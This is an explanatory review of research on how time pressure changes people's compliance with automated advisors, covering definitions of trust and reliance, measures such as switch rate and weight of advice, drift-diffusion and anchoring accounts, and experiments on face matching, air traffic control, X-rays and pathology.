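# Why people follow or reject automated advice under time pressure

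## Advice, compliance, trust and time pressure: the basic concepts

An automated advisor is a system that recommends a decision that a person can accept or reject. Examples include face-matching software at a border, a collision warning in a cockpit, a diagnostic model in a hospital and a robot that guides people out of a building. People often use these systems under time pressure, and psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have studied how that pressure affects people's responses to the advice.

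An officer at passport control has to judge whether the passport photograph shows the traveller at the desk. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports target times of 40 to 70 seconds for processing a passenger, and the officer has only a few of those seconds to compare the faces. Even with good photographs in a laboratory, people misjudge about 20 to 30 per cent of pairs of unfamiliar faces.

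The officer also has a face-recognition system, which turns the two images into a similarity score, compares the score with a threshold and displays "same" or "different". In the software that Hua and colleagues used, any score of 0.4 or more counted as a match. An officer who sees only the word "same" therefore cannot tell a doubtful pair at 0.42 from a clear one at 0.84.

Compliance means acting as the automated advisor recommends, for whatever reason. If the display shows "same" and the officer lets the traveller through, the officer has complied. The officer may believe the display, may have reached the same conclusion alone, or may just want the queue to move. Deviation means acting against the recommendation, in this case by sending the traveller for a second check. Neither term implies anything about the officer's opinion of the system.

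### Trust as an attitude

Most researchers call that opinion trust, and many use the definition in Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004). It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine.

Lee and See chose to define trust as an attitude. Other writers had defined it as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the act of relying on someone. To distinguish these, Lee and See used a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an officer has heard that the system makes few errors (a belief), feels confident in it (trust), and plans to follow the display in doubtful cases (an intention). Lee and See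 call the officer's resulting behaviour reliance.

Trust is an attitude that "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", as Lee and See put it. Their examples include operators who trust an automated system and mean to use it but do not have enough time to engage it. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under what influence* that trusting a system differs from believing it correct in a specific instance. An officer who trusts the software may still overrule it for a traveller whose scar is missing from the photograph. Another may think poorly of it but comply because a supervisor is timing the queue.

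Researchers do not always separate trust from compliance. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, measured trust partly by asking people about it and partly by how often they revised their predictions to match the model's. Researchers still disagree about whether behaviour can measure trust.

Trust in Lee and See's sense also requires that the person has something to lose. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, observe that trust becomes relevant only when people are unsure whether the system will perform well and face risks if it does not. Experimenters therefore have to create that risk. Some have tied bonuses to performance in a simulated pasteurisation plant, and others have exposed a convoy to simulated attack. Participants must also feel the risk. A volunteer who earns the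 same fee for right and wrong answers might follow a face-matching display without really trusting it.

Compliance also indicates trust only when the person has a real choice. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and Lee and See describe this definition as the most widely used. An officer ordered to obey the display has no such choice, so even perfect compliance would reflect the orders rather than trust.

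People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities calibration. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Overtrust can lead to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust can also be too coarse. If a face-matching system does well with sharp pictures and badly with blurred ones, but an officer trusts it about equally with both, the officer's trust has what Lee and See call poor resolution.

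### Warnings and silence

A face-matching display always shows an answer, whereas a cockpit warning is silent most of the time, and its silence is also information. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to such a warning system: compliance, which is acting when the system signals a danger, and reliance, which is taking no action or special precautions while it is silent.

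Compliance makes sense to the degree that alarms are true, and reliance to the degree that silence is safe. Suppose a warning sounds 20 times in a year, and on 15 of those occasions another aircraft is on a collision course. Alarms are then right 75 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the system misses a conflict in ten of 1,000 silent periods, so that silence is right 99 per cent of the time. A pilot could reasonably want to check an alarm before turning the aircraft and still feel at ease while the system is quiet.

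Real users follow this logic only in part. In an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were but kept responding to worthless ones until the end. The results suggested compliance and reliance might be separate dimensions of trust in warnings.

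Many studies of AI advice use "reliance" more loosely, to mean any case of following a recommendation. Campagner and colleagues, for instance, define it as the observable decision to follow or override a system's recommendation. Much of what these studies call reliance is compliance in the broad sense of acting as the advisor recommends.

### Counting how often people follow advice

Researchers can count different things depending on when the advice appears. In an advice-first design, the person sees the recommendation before judging. In an answer-first design, the person gives an initial answer, sees the recommendation, and then gives a final answer. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, calling them "AI-before" and "AI-after". Hua and colleagues used an answer-first design in their task with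 faces.

Whether people answer before or after seeing advice can affect how they use it. Earlier work that Swaroop and colleagues review found that answering first makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, though it may also lead experts to pay less attention to good advice because they have already done the work. Results from one order therefore may not hold for the other. Several common measures also require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, which only the answer-first order provides.

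Suppose the officer checks ten passports, giving an answer on each before seeing the advice. The advisor is right about seven and wrong about three, and the officer never changes an answer that the advisor agrees with.

| Passports | Officer's initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same as the advice | Right | Unchanged | Right |
| 1 | Same as the advice | Wrong | Unchanged | Wrong |
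| 2 | Against the advice | Right | Changed to the advice | Right |
| 1 | Against the advice | Wrong | Changed to the advice | Wrong |
| 1 | Against the advice | Wrong | Unchanged | Right |

The agreement rate is the share of all decisions that match the advice, including those the person would have made anyway. Here it is 90 per cent, or nine of the ten decisions. This overstates the officer's deference, because the officer had already reached six of those nine answers alone.

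The switch rate is the share of all decisions in which a person changes an initial answer to the advisor's answer. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person does so. If a person makes 10 decisions, initially disagrees with the advisor on 4 and switches on 3 of those, the switch rate is 3 out of 10, or 30 per cent, and the switch fraction is 3 out of 4, or 75 per cent.

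The choice between switch rate and switch fraction matters a great deal when time is short. If haste makes a passport officer's initial answers worse, they will differ more often from those of a fairly accurate advisor. Suppose the officer gives way in half of all disagreements. If disagreements rise from four to six in ten passports, the switch rate, measured over all passports, rises from 20 to 30 per cent, although the officer is no more inclined to give way. The switch fraction, measured over disagreements only, stays at 50 per cent.

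The names of these measures are not standard. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), "switch rate" means the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the advice, which would be 75 per cent for the officer in the table. Campagner and colleagues use "switch fraction" in two ways. In their review of earlier measures, they divide by initial disagreements. Later they use the term as a synonym for their own "deference strength", which divides by all recommendations. Anyone comparing percentages across studies has to check the denominator first.

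None of these measures shows whether following the advice was a good idea. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong or worse than an available alternative. An example of the latter is following a guide robot to a usable exit when a much nearer one is in plain view. The officer's final answer matched the advisor's on two of the three passports where the advice was wrong, so overreliance was 67 per cent.

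A stricter count would leave out the passport on which the officer and the advisor independently made the same mistake. *Adjust for Trust* does this by counting only cases of initial disagreement. The officer initially disagreed with wrong advice twice and switched to it once, so overreliance falls to 50 per cent. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists 13 studies that measured overreliance and eight that measured underreliance, the neglect of correct advice. The officer shows no underreliance. Following the advice raised the officer's right answers from seven to eight, although it also produced one new error.

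Two well-known tendencies shift these numbers in opposite directions. One is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and ignore contradictory information from other sources, even when that information is correct. For example, an officer may let a traveller through because the display reads "same", even though the traveller's face plainly differs from the photograph.

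Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person. For example, an officer might overrule the display when they would have deferred to a colleague who gave the same advice.

For numerical estimates, switching is too crude a measure, since a person can move part of the way. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends the weight of advice for such cases:

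weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a dispatcher thinks an ambulance will need 20 minutes, a system predicts 12, and the dispatcher settles on 14. The weight of advice is (14 − 20) / (12 − 20) = 0.75, so the dispatcher moved three quarters of the way toward the system's prediction. A value of zero means the person ignored the advice, one means they adopted it fully, and a negative value means they moved away from it.

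Campagner and colleagues give the formula with absolute values, which loses that last distinction. A dispatcher who responded to the advice by raising the estimate to 26 minutes would also score 0.75. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it does not show whether the change improved the estimate.

### Time pressure

Time pressure is a shortfall between the time a task needs and the time available, as the person experiences it. Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015), in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, compared three models of that experience. Participants read how much time a task required and how much they would have, and rated how much pressure they would feel. The relative difference model fitted the ratings best, both for the group and for individuals:

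time pressure = (time required − time available) / time required

A task that needs 60 seconds but gets 40 scores (60 − 40)/60, or 0.33. Zero means the time is just enough, and a negative score means there is time to spare. Because the shortfall is divided by the time required, being 20 seconds short on a ten-minute task scores only 0.03, whereas a plain difference would treat the two shortfalls as equal. The participants rated tasks described to them, so the formula measures the pressure people expect, which may differ slightly from what they feel during the task.

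The time required also varies from person to person. Without a limit, people typically take five or six seconds to compare two faces, according to research that Hua and colleagues cite. A two-second limit scores 0.67 for an officer who needs six seconds and 0.33 for one who needs three.

Believing that time is short can by itself worsen performance. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, the experimenters told some participants that the time allotted was typically too short for the task, a card game about gains and losses, and told others that it was typically enough. Those told it was too short did significantly worse.

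Experiments create time pressure in several ways, which do not all test the same thing. Some limit viewing time, which reduces the evidence participants can take in. Hua and colleagues, for example, removed the faces from the screen after a few seconds but let participants take as long as they liked to answer. Limiting response time instead reduces how long participants can think, including about the advice.

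With a visible clock and no penalty, people can keep looking and thinking, and the pressure comes from knowing that time is running out. Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, used two constantly updated displays to show people whether they were on track to meet a time target. Swaroop and colleagues put two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one for each puzzle.

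The length of the period that a time limit covers also matters. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, set a timeframe for a whole block of faces, and observers could use the displays to adjust how long they spent on each pair. A passport officer with a queue is in much the same position, because a long look at one passport leaves less time for the next.

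## How a deadline changes the weighing of evidence and advice

A passport officer who compares two faces while the screen reads "same" has to weigh what the faces show against the system's recommendation. Psychologists explain how a deadline affects this weighing in two main ways. In evidence-accumulation models, the officer gathers evidence until there is enough for one answer, and settles for less evidence when time is short. In the anchoring account, the officer starts from the advice and adjusts away from it, but stops too early when rushed.

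### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, one of the most successful evidence-accumulation models, represents a choice between two answers as a running tally of evidence that moves between two boundaries. Here, one boundary stands for following the advice and the other for rejecting it.

The tally starts somewhere between the boundaries for "same" and "different", and each glance at the faces moves it a little. Noticing a similar nose, for example, moves it toward "same". A single glance can mislead, so the tally sometimes moves the wrong way, but over time it drifts in the direction the evidence favours. When it reaches a boundary, the officer gives that answer.

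Advice can affect this process in two ways. It can shift the starting point, so that the officer needs less evidence to follow the advice than to reject it. It can also change the rate at which evidence accumulates, called the drift, if the officer interprets each new detail in light of the advice.

A deadline mainly affects the boundaries, meaning the amount of evidence people require before they decide. *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reviewed studies of air traffic control, driving, ship surveillance and image analysis. Every study in the review that increased time pressure found that people required less evidence, whether the experimenters tightened the deadline, showed more items per minute or asked for speed.

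In the ship surveillance task, people under tighter deadlines accumulated evidence faster, but the evidence was poorer and they made more errors. In air traffic control, time pressure biased people toward judging that two aircraft were in conflict, because missing a conflict is worse than raising a false alarm. When rushed, a controller with that bias would presumably be more likely to follow a warning and less likely to follow an all-clear.

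These models closely fitted decisions that took two to ten seconds on average. That range includes an officer's look at a passport, but it is less clear that a single tally can describe how a doctor reaches a diagnosis over several minutes.

### A worked example

Let *a* be the distance between the boundaries, *z* the distance of the starting point from the "reject" boundary, and *v* the drift toward the advice. If the noise is set to 1, the chance of following the advice is:

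P = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

The formula can be derived from the quantity e^(−2vx), where *x* is the tally's current position, because the average value of this quantity stays the same as the tally changes. The quantity starts at e^(−2vz) and ends at e^(−2va) if the person follows the advice, which has probability P, or at 1 if the person rejects it. So e^(−2vz) must equal P × e^(−2va) + (1 − P), and solving for P gives the formula. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (2016) has an equivalent expression for the error rate.

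Suppose the advice is wrong and the evidence points against it, with *v* = −1. The boundaries are 2 apart with plenty of time and 1 apart under pressure. A neutral person starts halfway between them, and a person who leans toward the advice starts 70 per cent of the way to the "follow" boundary. The table also shows the opposite case, in which the advice is right and *v* = 1.

| Evidence | Starting point | Compliance with time (a = 2) | Compliance under pressure (a = 1) |
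|---|---|---|---|
| Against the advice | Neutral | 12% | 27% |
| Against the advice | 70% of the way to the advice | 29% | 48% |
| For the advice | Neutral | 88% | 73% |
| For the advice | 70% of the way to the advice | 96% | 87% |

When the advice is wrong, the person who leans toward it follows it 29 per cent of the time without time pressure and 48 per cent of the time under pressure. The lean is the same proportion in both cases, but under pressure the person decides after gathering less evidence, and so has less chance to discover that the advice is wrong.

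Much of this increase has nothing to do with the advice. Someone who starts out neutral also gives the advised answer more often under time pressure, 27 per cent of the time instead of 12, because people make more mistakes when they hurry and a mistake here happens to match the advice. An initial lean toward the advice adds 17 percentage points without time pressure and 21 with it.

Haste also makes people reject more good advice. In the example, people follow correct advice less often, in 87 per cent of cases instead of 96. If the advisor is right in 80 per cent of cases, the overall agreement rate drops only slightly, from 82 to 79 per cent, so an experimenter who recorded only that rate would miss the sharp rise in overreliance.

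Moving the boundaries closer together lets a hurried person decide faster. With a neutral start, halving the distance between them cuts the average time spent gathering evidence by about 70 per cent.

A person might instead treat the advice as worth a fixed amount of evidence, so that the lean towards it does not shrink in proportion as the boundaries close in. With *a* = 2, a start 70 per cent of the way to the advice boundary is 0.4 units past the midpoint. If the person keeps those 0.4 units when *a* falls to 1, the start is 90 per cent of the way to the advice boundary, and compliance with wrong advice rises to 79 per cent.

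This can be a sensible policy. Someone who decides as soon as the advice and the evidence together make one answer likely enough would behave this way, and 0.4 units is the right allowance for an advisor that is correct about 69 per cent of the time. A sharp rise in compliance under a deadline therefore does not prove careless thinking.

### Does advice change the starting point or the rate?

A deadline affects advice that shifts the starting point differently from advice that changes the drift. Suppose wrong advice leaves the starting point neutral but weakens the drift against it from −1 to −0.5. Compliance then rises from 12 to 27 per cent when people have time, and from 27 to 38 per cent under pressure. The deadline therefore reduces the effect of the advice from 15 percentage points to 11, whereas it increased the effect of a shifted starting point.

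Research on other kinds of cues has not settled whether they shift the starting point of a decision, change the drift, or do both. *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias* found strong evidence that information about other people's choices shifts the starting point. *Developmental trajectory of social influence integration into perceptual decisions in children* cites work on adults in which social influence changed the drift. In *Prior information use and response caution in perceptual decision-making*, the most plausible model included both effects.

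For *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Van Rossum (2025) asked 74 participants to judge images resembling QR codes. Some received advice from an AI and others from a human. Each participant worked with advice that was 60 per cent accurate and advice that was 80 per cent accurate, both with sufficient time and under time pressure.

A drift-diffusion analysis showed that the advice mainly shifted the starting point of people's decisions, biasing them toward agreeing before they weighed the evidence. This bias was stronger when the advice was more accurate and when people were under time pressure, which suggests that rushing people can increase the bias itself.

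The effect of time pressure also depended on whether the advice came from an AI or a human. With enough time, participants were biased against the AI's 60 per cent accurate advice, even though it was better than a coin toss. Time pressure reduced this aversion but did not make people rely more on the AI's 80 per cent accurate advice. With human advisors, time pressure significantly increased agreement only when the advice was highly accurate. This pattern comes from a single study, reported in a thesis, and needs replication.

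### Studies of air traffic control and X-rays

*Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse* (Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues, 2021), a peer-reviewed study using a simulated air traffic control task, reached a different conclusion about the starting point. Its 24 participants saw pairs of aircraft on crossing paths and had eight seconds to decide whether the two would come too close. Each participant made 2,400 decisions over two sessions, half of them alone and half with an automated advisor that was right 90 per cent of the time. Following wrong advice reduced a participant's bonus nine times as much as rejecting right advice did.

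Without advice, participants answered correctly on 89 per cent of trials. Correct advice raised this to 94 per cent, and wrong advice lowered it to 73 per cent. Correct advice did not make participants faster. They took an average of 2.48 seconds to correctly reject wrong advice, compared with 2.02 seconds to answer correctly on matching trials without advice.

Strickland and colleagues analysed these results with the linear ballistic accumulator, a model in which each answer has its own tally of evidence and the first tally to reach its threshold determines the choice. With this model, they can separate two effects of advice. It can speed up the tally for the recommended answer, which they call excitation, or slow down the tally for the opposite answer, which they call inhibition. These effects look alike in the drift-diffusion model because a step toward one answer is always a step away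 from the other.

They found a little excitation and much more inhibition. They also tested a version of the model in which advice could give the recommended answer a head start, equivalent to a shifted starting point, and found no support for it.

Inhibition offers some protection against blind compliance. Strong excitation could produce an answer before the person has looked at the aircraft, but inhibition only holds back the alternative, so the person still needs evidence to answer. Inhibition also slows responses when the advice is wrong, which Strickland and colleagues point out could be a problem where time is very short. Their experiment did not vary the deadline, and participants usually answered in about two of the eight seconds allowed. The heavy penalty for following wrong advice also gave participants a good reason to look first.

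How people use an advisor depends on how reliable it is. In a later study of the same task, *Automated decision aids* (2023), Loft and co-workers compared advisors that were 75 and 95 per cent reliable. Participants mostly treated the less reliable one as advice to weigh against their own view. With the more reliable one, they accumulated evidence directly from its recommendation, so it had more independent influence over the decision.

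*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* reports that people rely largely on inhibition when the advisor is no better than they are, and start to use excitation when it is more reliable. A deadline could cause the same shift. An officer who is normally as accurate as the software may become much less accurate than it with only two seconds per face, and may then start to take answers from the display. This is an extrapolation, because these studies varied the advisor's reliability, not the time available.

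People may also demand more evidence when advice comes from a machine. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked participants to agree or disagree with advice about whether an X-ray showed a fracture. The advice supposedly came from an AI or from people, who were other participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. The analysis of each experiment included 46 participants, who saw messages telling them to hurry if they took too long.

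Participants took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to AI advice in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds longer in the second. In the model, a higher threshold for AI advice accounted for this delay, although the evidence for that was weaker in the second experiment. The rate of evidence accumulation did not clearly differ. Participants were also predisposed to agree with advice from either source, and this effect was 5 to 30 times larger than the extra caution toward the AI.

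If aversion to AI advice is extra caution, a deadline should reduce it, because rushed people don't have time to meet high thresholds. This would fit the Utrecht thesis, which found weaker aversion under time pressure. The two studies still differ on the mechanism, since van Rossum found that the starting point depended on the source of the advice and van Maanen and colleagues did not.

Averages can also hide different strategies. In *Is it auto or manual?*, participants judged the direction of moving dots with help from an algorithm that they knew to be right 70 per cent of the time. Response times revealed at least two groups. One quickly agreed with the recommendation, as if it were a better-than-chance guess, while the other tried to combine it with what they saw. A deadline would mainly put the second group under strain.

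### Anchoring on the advice

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a value or answer one has already seen. Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1974 that people start at the anchor and adjust away from it, but not far enough. Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible. Later researchers argued that stopping early can be a rational trade-off between accuracy and time.

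*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes anchoring on AI advice as giving the advice too much weight when combining it with other information. Suppose the evidence favours rejecting the advice by 4 to 1, while the advisor's record favours following it by 3 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 3 to 4 in favour of following the advice, so a person who weighs them properly rejects it. An anchored person who in effect counts the advice twice gets odds of 9 to 4 and follows it.

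Their first experiment tested whether more time reduces anchoring. Forty-seven people recruited online predicted whether students would pass or fail a course, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. They first practised on 15 cases and learned that the AI was 85 per cent accurate. They then judged 36 cases with the AI's prediction shown, in blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case.

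In eight of these cases, the experimenters had reversed a correct prediction so that the AI gave a wrong answer that participants could be expected to notice. Participants rejected 48 per cent of these predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. The estimated increase was one percentage point per second, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. The estimate is imprecise partly because each person saw only two reversed cases at each time limit.

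This result fits both the anchoring account and the drift-diffusion model, in which even a person who starts out neutral follows wrong advice more often when rushed. The experiment had no group working without advice, so it cannot show how many of the extra errors at 10 seconds came from the AI's prediction and how many from reading ten facts too quickly.

In the second experiment, with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues gave the AI only seven of the ten facts so that participants had information it lacked. One group worked alone, with 25 seconds per case. The other groups saw the AI's predictions. One had 17.5 seconds for every case, another had 10 or 25 seconds at random, and a third had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. A fourth had the same schedule as the third and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

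When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, extra time alone did little to improve the accuracy of people who saw its prediction. People working alone were right 61.8 per cent of the time, but those who saw the AI's prediction and had the same 25 seconds were right only 37.5 per cent of the time, about the same as the groups with constant or random time. Accuracy rose to 43.8 per cent among those who also saw the AI's confidence. It is unclear from the design whether seeing the AI's confidence would have helped without the extra time.

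The short time limit also did not increase agreement. When the AI had high confidence, people on the schedule without explanation had 10 seconds and agreed with it 84 per cent of the time. The groups with constant or random time averaged 17.5 seconds and agreed about 88 per cent of the time. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that giving people more time with the AI's advice only when its confidence was low may have made the AI look worse than it was.

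### Where the two accounts differ

Anchoring and the drift-diffusion model overlap a good deal, since a starting point near the advice is a kind of anchor and closer boundaries are a way of stopping early. They differ most clearly when the advice is right. Anchoring implies that haste increases compliance with both good and bad advice, because a person who stops adjusting early stays with the advice. Compliance would reach 100 per cent if there were no time to adjust. In the drift-diffusion model, haste lowers compliance with good advice. As the boundaries close in, compliance approaches the starting point, which would be 70 per cent in the worked example, whether the advice is right or wrong.

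The first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues partly tests the drift-diffusion model, which implies that people disagree with right advice more often with a 10-second limit than with longer ones. In the 28 cases where the researchers had not reversed the AI's prediction, participants disagreed with it about 10 per cent of the time at every time limit. This does not necessarily count against the model, because about a quarter of those predictions were wrong, and haste could have made people accept more of the wrong ones while rejecting more of the right ones. Separate figures for right and wrong predictions would be more informative.

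Response times are less useful for telling the accounts apart. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people who took longer over a decision were less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On the anchoring account, this is because moving away from the advice takes time. A starting point close to the advice would produce the same pattern, because the tally has further to travel to reach the other boundary. People may also take longer over a case because they already doubt the advice.

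Answer-first designs, in which people answer before seeing the advice, are more promising. People may anchor on their own answer instead of the advice, and a short deadline for reconsidering should then make switching less common. But if a rushed first answer rests on less evidence, the advice has less to outweigh, and switching should become more common. Hua and colleagues found more switching under time pressure, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found a higher weight of advice (0.54 compared with 0.48). However, Hua and colleagues limited only the time for viewing the faces. A clearer test would give everyone the same time to form a first answer and then vary how long they have to reconsider it.

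## What experiments show about time pressure and compliance

Researchers have tested how time pressure affects compliance in tasks ranging from spotting targets for a drone to estimating how much of a tissue sample is tumour. Many found that people followed an automated advisor more often when rushed. Others found no change, and in one experiment people followed good advice less often.

### Drones and faces

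*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) reports an early experiment in which participants used an automated aid to detect targets in a simulated drone mission. The experiment varied the aid's reliability and the time people had to evaluate its recommendations. People under time pressure depended on the aid more. This improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

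Arithmetic explains both results. Suppose a hurried operator working alone is right 75 per cent of the time and, because of the deadline, hands 20 more decisions in every 100 to the aid. If the aid is right 95 per cent of the time, the operator can expect about four more correct decisions per 100. If the aid is right 60 per cent of the time, the operator can expect three fewer.

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, operators tended to comply and performed as well as the aid alone or better. The 2013 study then varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy, because an operator who can spot the target at a glance has little to gain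 from advice.

Rice and colleagues suggested that adding time pressure might make people use reliable aids more. Doing this would be risky outside a laboratory, where an aid's reliability can vary from case to case, perhaps without anyone knowing when it has dropped.

Hua and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from an answer-first design. They recruited 129 people online to judge whether the two faces in each of 78 pairs showed the same person, which was true of half the pairs. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds, depending on the block. Participants answered "same" or "different" and said whether they were guessing, probably right or definitely right. They then saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again.

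Participants knew the system was right on 92.3 per cent of pairs. The software behind it had judged every pair correctly, so the experimenters reversed its answer on six pairs, two at each viewing time. They chose pairs with scores close to the software's threshold, where a real system would be most likely to fail.

The system's advice raised average accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, and it helped most when people had the least time. The published averages imply that accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points with two seconds of viewing (from 63 to 78 per cent) and by about 12 points with ten seconds (from 68 to 80 per cent). Participants would still have done much better by accepting all the system's answers, which means they overruled it many times when it was right.

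Participants changed their answer on 17.7 per cent of pairs when they had two seconds, 17.0 per cent when they had five and 14.8 per cent when they had ten. These figures include any change between "same" and "different", but nearly all the changes were toward the system's answer, so they are close to switch rates. The rates at two and five seconds were significantly higher than the rate at ten. Hua and colleagues point out that rushed participants had more wrong answers to correct, so they may have switched more often without being any more willing to defer to the system.

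The researchers also predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors under time pressure, but they found no significant increase. On the pairs that the system got wrong, participants' accuracy fell after they saw its answer by 44 per cent of its initial level with two seconds of viewing, 45 per cent with five and 31 per cent with ten. The falls were larger at the two shorter viewing times, as predicted, but each person saw only two such pairs at each viewing time. With so few errors, the experiment could easily have missed a real increase, so it does not rule out that time pressure makes people accept more bad advice.

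This experiment was the second attempt. An earlier preregistered experiment, with a large sample and a different face-matching test, had results that leaned the same way but were not statistically significant. Hua and colleagues think participants did so well on that test without help that the advice had little room to improve their answers, so they chose a different test for the second experiment. Their explanation is plausible, but the effect still reached significance in only one of two attempts, and on a test chosen to leave people more room for error.

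Participants' confidence made a much larger difference than viewing time. When the system was right, participants switched to its answer on 30 per cent of the pairs where they had been guessing, 16 per cent where they had felt probably right and 6.7 per cent where they had felt definitely right. When the system was wrong, the figures were almost the same, at 33, 15.4 and 6.7 per cent.

Part of this pattern arises because unsure people are wrong more often and so disagree more often with an accurate system. That cannot explain all of it, because switching rates differed more than fourfold, while initial answers were wrong 43 per cent of the time when participants were guessing and 26 per cent when they felt certain. However, confidence was similar at all three viewing times, so a loss of confidence probably does not explain why participants switched more when they had less time.

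### Experts and shortened searches

The volunteers in these face-matching experiments had no particular expertise. The participants in *Stuck on Suggestions* were 28 people who worked in pathology, more than half with over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

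The average weight of advice rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. However, the study's formula ignores the direction of a change, so a move away from the advice also raises the score.

Two estimates made two weeks apart will differ somewhat even if the advice has no influence, and hurried estimates probably differ more. Some of the increase may therefore reflect inconsistency rather than the AI's influence. In a regression predicting each final estimate from the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. This supports the main result, although less consistent first estimates could also have raised the AI's weight.

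The countdown did not make the pathologists abandon correct judgements more often. Wrong AI advice turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7 per cent each. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires.

Those errors were larger under time pressure. The estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. But there were only 19 cases in each condition, and they varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

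People under time pressure may also comply because they look less carefully. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey asked participants to search for target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid, and tracked how much of the image they inspected. Time pressure worsened target detection for people working alone but not for those with the aid.

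Participants searched less when they were under time pressure and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that people followed the aid without thoroughly checking its recommendations. But people with the aid always did worse than the aid would have done alone, so they must have rejected some of its correct advice.

### Does the advice come first or second?

Swaroop and colleagues tested both orders with the same puzzles. Participants played doctors who had to prescribe a medicine for each sick alien by applying logical rules to its symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a less effective one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. The researchers counted following a less effective or wrong recommendation as overreliance.

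Participants under time pressure saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Its text turned orange when ten seconds remained and red at zero, but people could keep working. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider once they saw it.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with timers on in alternate blocks. Overreliance in the advice-first condition was 51 per cent without the timers and 56 per cent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

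The habits people formed under pressure seem to have hidden part of the effect. Participants who began without timers worked differently in that first block than in their later block without timers. By then they had learned to solve the puzzles quickly, and they kept doing so after the timers were removed.

Swaroop and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without any. When people saw the advice before answering, overreliance was 41 per cent without time pressure and 59 per cent with it, a statistically significant difference. When people answered first, overreliance was 36 per cent without time pressure and 44 per cent with it. Overreliance differed reliably between the two orders only under time pressure.

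The contrast between the experiments matters for interpreting Hua and colleagues and *Stuck on Suggestions*, which also had each person work under several time conditions. If habits carried over from one condition to the next, both studies may have underestimated the effect of time pressure. Similarly, staff who learn to accept advice quickly during a busy period at work might keep doing so in a quiet one.

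Overreliance also lowered scores less in these puzzles than one might expect, because a less effective medicine still earned half credit. A person in a hurry could reasonably accept it and move on. In the second experiment, time pressure cut the average time per puzzle in the advice-first condition from 76 to 41 seconds, while the average score fell only from 77 to 74 per cent. Among people without AI advice, the average score fell from 66 to 51 per cent.

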